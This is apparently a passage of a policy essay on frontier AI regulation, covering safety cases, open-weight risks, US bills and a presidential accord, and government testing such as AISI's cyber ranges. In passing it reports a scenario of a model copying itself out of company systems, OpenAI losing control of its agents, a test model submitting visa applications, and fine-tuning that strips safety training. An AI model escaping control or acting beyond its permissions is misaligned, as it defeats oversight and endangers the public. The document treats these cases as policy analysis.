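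Because no test can rule out failure, standards should also cover how to respond when one occurs. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' frameworks concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would respond together. It proposes a public registry of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. Developers, cloud providers and operators of essential services would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. A regulator could then find out before an emergency that two companies were each waiting for the other to act first.

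### Is it too early?

Critics of early standards have a reasonable case. If the science of testing is this weak, a detailed rule could force companies to spend money on the wrong tests and give the public false confidence. Legislators also find it hard to repeal a rule once an industry of consultants has grown up around it.

The case for delaying safety standards is strongest for rules that set a passing score or require proof that a model has no hidden aims. It is much weaker for rules on encrypting files, restricting access and keeping records, because companies already know how to do these things and don't need a better theory of deception first. Delay also has a downside, because models are improving faster than the methods for testing them.

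One reply is to write standards that a regulator can update. A legislature would set the duty and the harms to prevent, and an agency would choose the tests and thresholds. The EU's Code partly does this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, so developers' obligations rise as the field improves. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing the Code regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years now looks slow when a benchmark can go from nearly impossible to solved in eight months. European standards bodies have also been late with the technical standards for other parts of the AI Act, so the power to update a rule doesn't guarantee timely updates. A regulator that can tighten a standard can usually loosen it too, often with little public attention, so a movement would have to follow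 those decisions long after the law passed.

Another reply is to make the developer write a safety case, a document that sets out why its system is safe enough for a particular use and backs each claim with evidence. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and several other industries have since adopted it. For a frontier model, the main claim might be that it can't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, or that its safeguards block dangerous requests. A regulator can then challenge the weakest step in the argument instead of rerunning every test.

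Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their frameworks, but safety engineers have criticized the AI versions so far. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that these concentrate too much on release. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, they write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They say an AI safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training methods and the company's management, and the developer should update it until the model is retired. Otherwise it becomes "paper safety", an exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

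A safety case can't supply missing evidence, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu add that failures in aviation are better understood than those in AI and are constrained by physical limits that AI lacks. But requiring a safety case does shift the burden of proof to the company. Under an ordinary testing rule, a company can release a model because nobody has found a problem. Under a safety-case rule, it would have to explain why finding no problem is sufficient, and a regulator could reject that explanation. The method would achieve very little if the regulator lacked the expertise or legal power to reject a bad argument.

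### Would standards protect the biggest companies?

Unlike a start-up, a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and security staff over billions of dollars in revenue. Large companies also have more influence over what counts as good practice. If "state of the art" means whatever the richest developer does, every improvement that developer makes raises costs for its rivals.

The best way to limit the burden of safety standards is to apply them to very few companies. The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, though they warned that the AI Act's compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it. Anyone training a frontier model is already spending hundreds of millions of dollars, so a month of testing adds only modestly to the cost. The Code also lets smaller companies submit less detailed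 reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

Another exemption covers any model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and shows no sign of greater danger. This should help companies that are catching up, but they need detailed knowledge of the older model. A company has that knowledge of its own models, and perhaps of an open-weight one, but not of a competitor's closed model. Established companies can therefore use the exemption more easily than newcomers. The AI Office could correct this by publishing reference results that any company can compare its models with.

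Exemptions should depend more on what a model can do than on how many people the company employs. A ten-person firm with a model that can design a pandemic virus needs the same safeguards as Google. Public money for testing would help such a firm without lowering the standard.

### Can standards work for open-weight models?

Many safeguards depend on the developer running the model, so they stop working once people can download the weights. Users can switch off external filters and remove the model's own restraints through fine-tuning, a short round of further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that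 open-weight models lag the best closed models by only several months.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting open-weight models and points out that closed models have a similar weakness. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. That is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services, but the two cases still differ because OpenAI can inspect what customers upload and withdraw the service, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither.

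A standard for open-weight models therefore has to apply mainly before release. Testers should examine the version a malicious user could create as well as the one the developer plans to release. OpenAI did this for the open-weight models it released in August 2025 and reported that even versions it had fine-tuned for harm stayed below its "High" threshold. Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this approach resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Methods for removing knowledge from a finished model are weaker, and the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, according to the Singapore Consensus. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers build safeguards into the model and match them to recognised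 risk standards, but notes that the techniques are at an early stage.

These measures could justify releasing many open-weight models, but some would still be too dangerous to release. Regulators could assess how much danger a new model adds beyond that of models people can already download. This avoids blocking a model that adds no danger, but a series of small increases can add up to a large one. The EU's Code has a similar problem because it exempts a closed model from the security rules if any open-weight model is more capable. Each powerful open release therefore reduces the number of closed models that companies have to protect.

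## Who should be able to stop a dangerous model?

No US federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Courts can order a company to stop a dangerous practice under older laws, and California wants such an order against OpenAI, but lawsuits are slow and a model could be on sale within a week. Several members of Congress want to give the federal government the power to act faster. For now, it relies on a voluntary agreement and its informal influence over the companies.

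### The accord and its deadlines

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, which calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

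Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Each company makes every decision about its own releases and also hires the auditor.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the accord. Its name reflects Trump's instruction that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to give early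 warning of breaches and hacks. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification "will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting.

In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each must form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

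A company that misses one of these dates breaks no law, though it does break a public promise. Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December, receive the first report in 2028 and still meet the deadline. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, as it has done with companies' privacy policies, but only if its leaders wanted to. The dates at least give journalists and campaigners something to check on 1 February.

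The administration's informal influence may matter more than the accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants federal regulation, says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, likewise describe one of the new licensing proposals as formalising what the administration already does. Companies evidently wait for approval that no statute requires, probably because they want federal contracts and fear retaliation from the administration.

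The public doesn't know what tests a model has to pass, how often officials say no, or whether some companies get easier treatment. A law on stopping models would partly put an existing practice into writing, with criteria the public could read and companies could challenge.

### Who has to prove what

The proposals in Congress use four legal tools, which differ mainly in who has to prove something and when.

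| Tool | Who has the burden | What they must show | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer | The model is safe enough | Before release, or before internal use |
| Emergency order | The government | The danger is serious and close | At any time, often before a full hearing |
| Duty of care | The government or a person suing | The developer did not take reasonable steps | Usually after something goes wrong |
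| Liability | The victim | The model caused the harm and, under most rules, the developer was at fault | After the harm |

Licensing is the hardest on developers because any doubt counts against them. Under US drug regulation, for example, a manufacturer must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. But nobody can prove that a frontier model has no hidden dangers, so a regulator would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a very cautious one might approve almost nothing.

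A licence is also worth little if the regulator relies on the applicant's own checks. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's employees. It grounded the aircraft with an emergency order in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

Emergency orders are useful for dangers that nobody foresaw. But the government has to build its case quickly, from evidence held mostly by the company, and the company must be able to obey. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a model and require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems. The second requirement matters because OpenAI did not know it had lost control of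 its agents in July until Hugging Face told it.

A duty of care requires a company to behave reasonably, which is easier to judge than whether its model is safe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps. This would put some of the burden on the company before anything goes wrong. However, courts often judge what is reasonable by what other careful firms do, and all the frontier developers may be taking the same risk. A court can still find that a whole industry has fallen short, as a US appeals court did in 1932 when it held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios. But radios were cheap and known to work, and no one can say the same of most safeguards against a deceptive model.

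Liability needs no regulator or agreed test. The company, which knows the most about its model, decides how careful to be and pays if it gets this wrong. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion believes its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $500 million, so liability gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but no insurer could cover the remaining $4.5 trillion.

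### Five proposals

The House and Senate were considering three serious bills on frontier AI in early December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senate leaders discussed their own draft in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises its terms from Reuters reporting. Anthropic circulated another draft to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October.

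| Proposal | Who tests | Approval before release | Internal use | What allows a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy), a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | No separate licence, but the model must meet federal standards | Testing comes before internal use | The commerce secretary judges the model unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff), introduced on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | Yes | The licence applies to release | The regulator withholds approval |
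| FRONTIER Act (Trahan), revised from a July bill | Independent verification organisations | No | The July bill's emergency power also covered development | In the July bill, an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar), no text published | In dispute | None reported | Reports mention only release | The government judges the model unsafe, and the company can challenge this in court |
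| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | No | Some rules on escapes and automated AI research | A federal court grants the Commerce Department's request |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the five. Its most unusual provision would let CAISI, the government's testing body, impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require developers to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Depending on the final wording, a company in Hugging Face's position might no longer have to prove that the developer had been careless.

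The sponsors' own description is a little milder. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations and "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, says the companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

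Targeted News Service reported the introduction of Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the only one of the five with a full licensing system. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every AI company to have truly independent monitors inside it.

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Going by Anthropic's December disclosure, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would fall below that threshold, though the regulator could adjust it. Trahan's revised version has no formal Republican co-leader so far and sets no binding federal safety standards.

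Outside checks under FRONTIER would also be stricter for some companies than for others. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, the July bill would require a large developer to get a certificate showing only that it follows its chosen framework. FAI says licensed verifiers would judge whether safety practices were good enough at only the very largest developers. A fast-growing company could therefore pass its audit with a weak framework.

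FRONTIER improves on California's law in one respect. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists theft of a model's parameters and loss of control among the incidents developers must report, with no stated requirement that anyone be killed or injured. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack.

The most contested question is who does the testing. The Senate negotiators disagreed about it in September, when Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to do the testing at first because a private market in independent assurance doesn't exist yet. It says approved private bodies could gradually take over, with the government always keeping the authority to act. The proposal fits the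 evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits on letting clients choose their assessors, but it assumes that the government can hire enough testers.

In a 16 September letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), a broad group of organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, asked as a minimum for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. SAFE meets both demands. FRONTIER does not meet the first, and a licence that begins at release would not fully meet the second.

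None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and the current Congress has only a few weeks left.

### One model under six sets of rules

Imagine a company with a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The company's engineers have used it internally for two months, nobody has been harmed, and the company wants to release it in four weeks.

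Under the accord, the company's own team should be monitoring the model, and the outside auditor should check that the monitoring works. If the auditor is worried, the board committee hears about it and decides what to do. Michael's reporting system is for warnings of breaches and hacks, and there have been none. Officials might still quietly ask the company to wait, and the company would probably agree, but nobody outside would know why.

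The SAFE AI Act would have applied two months earlier. Government evaluators would have tested the model before the engineers started to use it, and the company would have had to meet a federal standard for models with this skill. If the model failed, the company might have had to keep it on an isolated network or give fewer people access. But if the model appeared in the first 18 months after the law passed, only the emergency power would be in force. Officials would then have to argue that a model that had gone two months without incident posed an immediate danger.

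Under MONITOR, the company might not need approval for the two months of internal use, because the licence applies to release. It would have to satisfy the regulator before selling access. The regulator could refuse because of what the model can do, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. But if someone had stolen the model's parameters during the first month, the refusal would come too late.

A verifier under FRONTIER would look at how the company manages the risk, and would probably approve if the company had a sensible plan and was following it. The commerce secretary could use the July bill's emergency power only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent, and the company's lawyers would cite the same two months as evidence that the danger was not imminent.

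The Senate draft would let the commerce secretary ask the company what it had done to prevent a disaster. A good answer might include limits on who can use the model and a programme to warn the owners of vulnerable networks. If the government still judged the model unsafe, it could block the release. The company could then go to court, where the outcome could depend largely on how far the final text required judges to defer to the government's experts.

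Anthropic's draft would reverse the order by requiring the Commerce Department to go to court first and persuade a judge that the model posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. The release could go ahead unless the judge acted within four weeks. Federal courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so in an emergency, but judges want specific evidence, and the government would have little to offer beyond test results and expert opinion.

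The example is hard because nobody has yet misused the dangerous capability. Only SAFE and MONITOR would require the company to satisfy an outside party before release, and only SAFE would clearly require this before internal use. Nobody would have a claim under a liability rule because there is no victim, although the prospect of future claims might make the company more careful about the launch.

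### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

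The numbers are the same as in SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, so the company probably took them from a definition that a legislature had already passed. There is a reasonable case for a high bar. Blocking a model is drastic and can cut off millions of users, and courts and consumer agencies already deal with smaller harms. A high bar also makes it harder for officials to use the power against a company they simply dislike.

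The complaint about body counts is partly unfair. The threshold describes the size of disaster the government fears, so 50 people don't have to die before it can act. US regulators also routinely put a price on life. The Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, 50 deaths come to about $650 million, not far from the draft's other figure. But a model that could foreseeably help someone kill 40 people would fall below the threshold, and it is hard to explain to the public why officials should have to leave it on sale.

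The procedure is a bigger problem than the numbers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh how leaving the model available might harm the public. A judge who followed the text closely would therefore consider the harm from blocking a model more carefully than the harm from leaving it available.

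The evaluators would also be weak, because the draft sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim thinks the draft handles company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER does.

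Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. His reply did not change the court procedure.

### The fear of political control

Anthropic has its own reasons to distrust the executive branch. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company is now more worried about government enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

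That criticism of the draft is fair, but the fear behind it needs an answer. A president who controls a licensing office could delay a critic's model and approve a donor's without proper scrutiny. The office might also start asking for favours unrelated to safety, such as changes to what a model tells users about politics. Civil-liberties groups should be as worried about this as developers are.

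Keeping the law weak does not remove the danger, however, because the administration already seems to hold up releases without a law, and a company can't appeal against an informal request such as a phone call. A statute could make the regulator publish its criteria, decide by a fixed date and give written reasons, with confidential details removed. It could also limit the grounds for refusal to listed dangers, so the regulator couldn't refuse a model because of its politics.

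Courts would still have a large role. An emergency order could take effect immediately and expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it. The government could then stop a dangerous model without first winning a case, and the company would get a prompt hearing. The main drawback is that a mistaken order could cost a company a month of sales, a heavy loss for a start-up but a tolerable one for a firm with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

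An administration can also abuse its discretion by doing nothing. Trump thinks AI companies should police themselves, and a commerce secretary who agrees could leave a strong power unused for four years. A law could guard against this by requiring the regulator to explain its approvals as well as its refusals, and by letting state attorneys general ask a court to order the regulator to act when it ignores a clear violation.

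### Open-weight models

Developers who publish their models' parameters object that licensing would burden them most. An open-weight release is permanent, so a regulator would probably demand much more evidence before approving one. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that open weights should have a legal safe harbour because Chinese laboratories have become their default source worldwide. If American developers stopped publishing, many users would download a Chinese model that no American regulator had examined.

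The best argument for deciding before release is that a release can't be undone. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. An emergency order could make websites remove the files, but it couldn't reach copies already on people's machines. Liability is also hard to apply, because the person who causes the harm may have altered the model and may be impossible to find.

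A conditional safe harbour would answer part of the objection. A developer whose model passed the required tests, including tests on versions altered to remove the safeguards, could publish the weights and be protected from most lawsuits over what others later did with them. Most open-weight models are well behind the frontier and should pass easily. The rule would still block a few of the strongest, and it would do nothing about Chinese models, which are a matter for export controls and diplomacy.

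### The 18-month wait

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, which would be unusually quick, the testing rules would begin in September 2028. Hashim reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027, so the bill's provisions on automated AI research might come too late.

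Some delay is reasonable because the regulator has to hire evaluators, get them security clearances, write the standards and take public comments on them. A rushed rule is also easier for a company to overturn in court. The emergency power would begin almost immediately and is meant to cover the delay, but it is a poor substitute because officials would have to use it without evaluators inside the companies to tell them what was happening.

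Congress could phase in the requirements. Developers could start notifying the government of new internal models within weeks, since this takes only a form and a secure mailbox. The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days for its three main sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing of verifiers. This suggests that at least some sponsors think half a year is enough. Standards that depend on unsettled science, such as limits on how fast capabilities may grow, could follow later.

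Six of the companies have promised the White House that they will have external auditors by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January. These promises also weaken the case for giving them until the autumn of 2028 to comply with a law that requires the same things.

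## How can governments gain the expertise to oversee AI?

Licensing and emergency orders both depend on someone in government being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In the United States, that job would largely fall to CAISI, which gets $10 million a year and has no permanent director.

### Counting capacity

Campaigners can measure most of a state's capacity to oversee AI. An agency needs a budget, technical staff, salaries high enough to keep them, and computers to run tests on. Staff who study weapons risks need security clearances. The agency also needs a legal right to examine models, and somebody in government needs the power to act on its findings.

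| Body | Staff | Yearly money | Right to examine models | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | More than 100 technical staff | About $80 million | None in law; developers agree to tests | Advises ministers and other agencies |
| CAISI (United States) | Enough money for about 28 specialists | $10 million | None in law; developers agree to tests | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, including over 40 in its safety unit | Part of the Commission's budget | Can demand information and evaluate models | Can require changes and impose fines |
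| California's Office of Emergency Services | 1,914 posts, nearly all for other work | $3 billion, mostly for grants and disaster funding | Receives reports but can't test models | None; only the Attorney General can sue for penalties |

Britain's AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, but it has no legal powers. It is a research organisation inside a government department and depends on developers' goodwill. The European Commission has legal powers but fewer people to use them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In August the two units handling compliance and frontier risks had 71 people in total, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Those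 people are stretched, because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the AI Office's responsibilities at well over 100. However, the AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

California's totals (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026) are of very little use for assessing SB 53, because the office mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. A better measure would be the number of staff who can spot a weak argument in a developer's risk assessment.

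The United States is in the worst position of the four, although it is home to most of the leading developers. House members note in a letter published by ARI (2026) that Congress set aside $10 million for CAISI out of $1.85 billion for its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI's actual funding for 2026 is about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP also estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the administration assigned it in its own AI plan. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

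Hardly anyone in Washington opposes giving CAISI more resources. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed in April how good models had become at hacking. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law, so a campaign that stops after authorisation may not secure any funding.

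CAISI also has problems largely unrelated to money. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). An Associated Press report from November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), says the centre has been renamed CAISSI (the last two letters stand for "super intelligence") and has stopped publishing its research.

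### Competing with the developers for staff

IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, or about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, CAISI's entire $10 million would pay for 28 people. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising research jobs at base salaries of roughly $300,000 to more than $500,000, and OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

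No government will match that, but AISI's experience suggests that governments don't have to. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government job offers access to several companies' models and to classified evidence, and a chance to influence policy. These attractions probably work best on people who have already made their money, and may be less persuasive to young engineers paying London rent.

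Security clearances further limit whom governments can hire. A top-secret clearance in the United States often takes more than six months to obtain and normally requires citizenship, which rules out many researchers at American AI developers.

### AISI and the simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. One, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

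No model had finished AISI's cyber range before April 2026, when Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed AISI's other range, which simulates industrial equipment. By May, AISI needed a harder test.

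AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that represents the network of a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. In Zero Energy, AISI followed many standard defensive practices and planted no weakness, so a model would have to discover a way in that the designers had missed.

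| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

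Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Twelve successes out of twelve imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 78% on this network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

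Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A setup error gave the models more initial access to the internal network than AISI intended, though no passwords. The Zero Energy network is also smaller than most company networks and has no security team monitoring it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) still describes a rapid advance since April, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network supports that.

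At the median costs, the 23 successful runs would have used less than $7,000 in model time. Nearly all the expense came from the months of skilled work beforehand, which helps explain why staff matter more than computers in IFP's budget. But AISI warned in July that testing with a small computing budget can make a model look safer than it is, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported.

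The government used the result the day AISI published it, when NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reconsider their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the advice is to take anything off the internet that doesn't need to be there, install security updates within hours, and assume that a risk analysis from 2025 is out of date. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, which gives companies a rough deadline. It also cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

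This compares well with the American response to Mythos in April. IFP describes a hastily assembled White House task force, an impromptu meeting with the heads of banks, and a federal cyber defence agency that still had no access to the model weeks after its release. The comparison is slightly unfair to America, since Britain had had eight months' warning by December.

AISI's work had no visible effect on the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute tested an early version from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the results became public on 1 December. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, which in its framework can mean that a model is able to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general instruction. AISI's finding supports that rating, so the public no longer has to rely on the company's word. But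 British law would not have let AISI stop the launch even if the results had been worse.

### Paying for more

Special pay scales are the simplest way for governments to recruit experts. IFP says NIST can already pay senior researchers above the normal limit under authorities for scientific posts. American bank regulators have set their own pay since 1989, because Congress accepted that they had to compete with banks for staff.

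Secondments are quicker. Universities, states and nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency under an existing law, and other agencies can lend theirs. IFP considers this a stopgap because borrowed staff take their knowledge with them when they leave. Staff borrowed from developers would bring more current knowledge, but someone who expects to return to OpenAI in a year would find it hard to criticise the company.

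A levy would make AI companies pay for oversight. A charge of 0.3% on a developer with $30 billion in revenue would raise $90 million, slightly more than IFP thinks CAISI needs. The US nuclear regulator gets most of its budget from industry fees, but fees can also give an industry influence over its regulator. American drug companies began paying for product reviews in 1992, and in return the Food and Drug Administration accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems. Drug companies also negotiate the agency's performance goals every five years, when the fees come up for renewal. An AI levy should go to the regulator at a rate fixed in law, with no concessions in return. For the same reason, a movement should be wary of the EPIC Act, a bill that would let industry and philanthropies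 support CAISI through a foundation.

Public computing helps most with open-weight models. AISI has priority access to Britain's national AI supercomputers, so it can study the internals of such a model for as long as it likes without the developer's permission. It can't do that with a closed model, because the developer keeps the parameters. A legal right of access would solve this problem, but more computing power would not.

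### Resident inspectors

Governments have placed inspectors inside nuclear power companies and banks for decades, as the SAFE AI Act would do with evaluators at AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. It normally keeps at least two at each site and moves them after seven years so they don't become too attached to the plant.

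The nuclear regulator had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio when acid ate a large hole in the reactor's steel lid. By the time workers found the hole in March 2002, only about a centimetre of lining was holding back the pressure. The inspectors had seen clues, such as filters clogged with rust, but had not understood them. The regulator's headquarters did worse, letting Davis-Besse postpone a shutdown for inspection even though it suspected a problem at plants of this type. The regulator's inspector general concluded that headquarters did so in large part to spare the owner expense.

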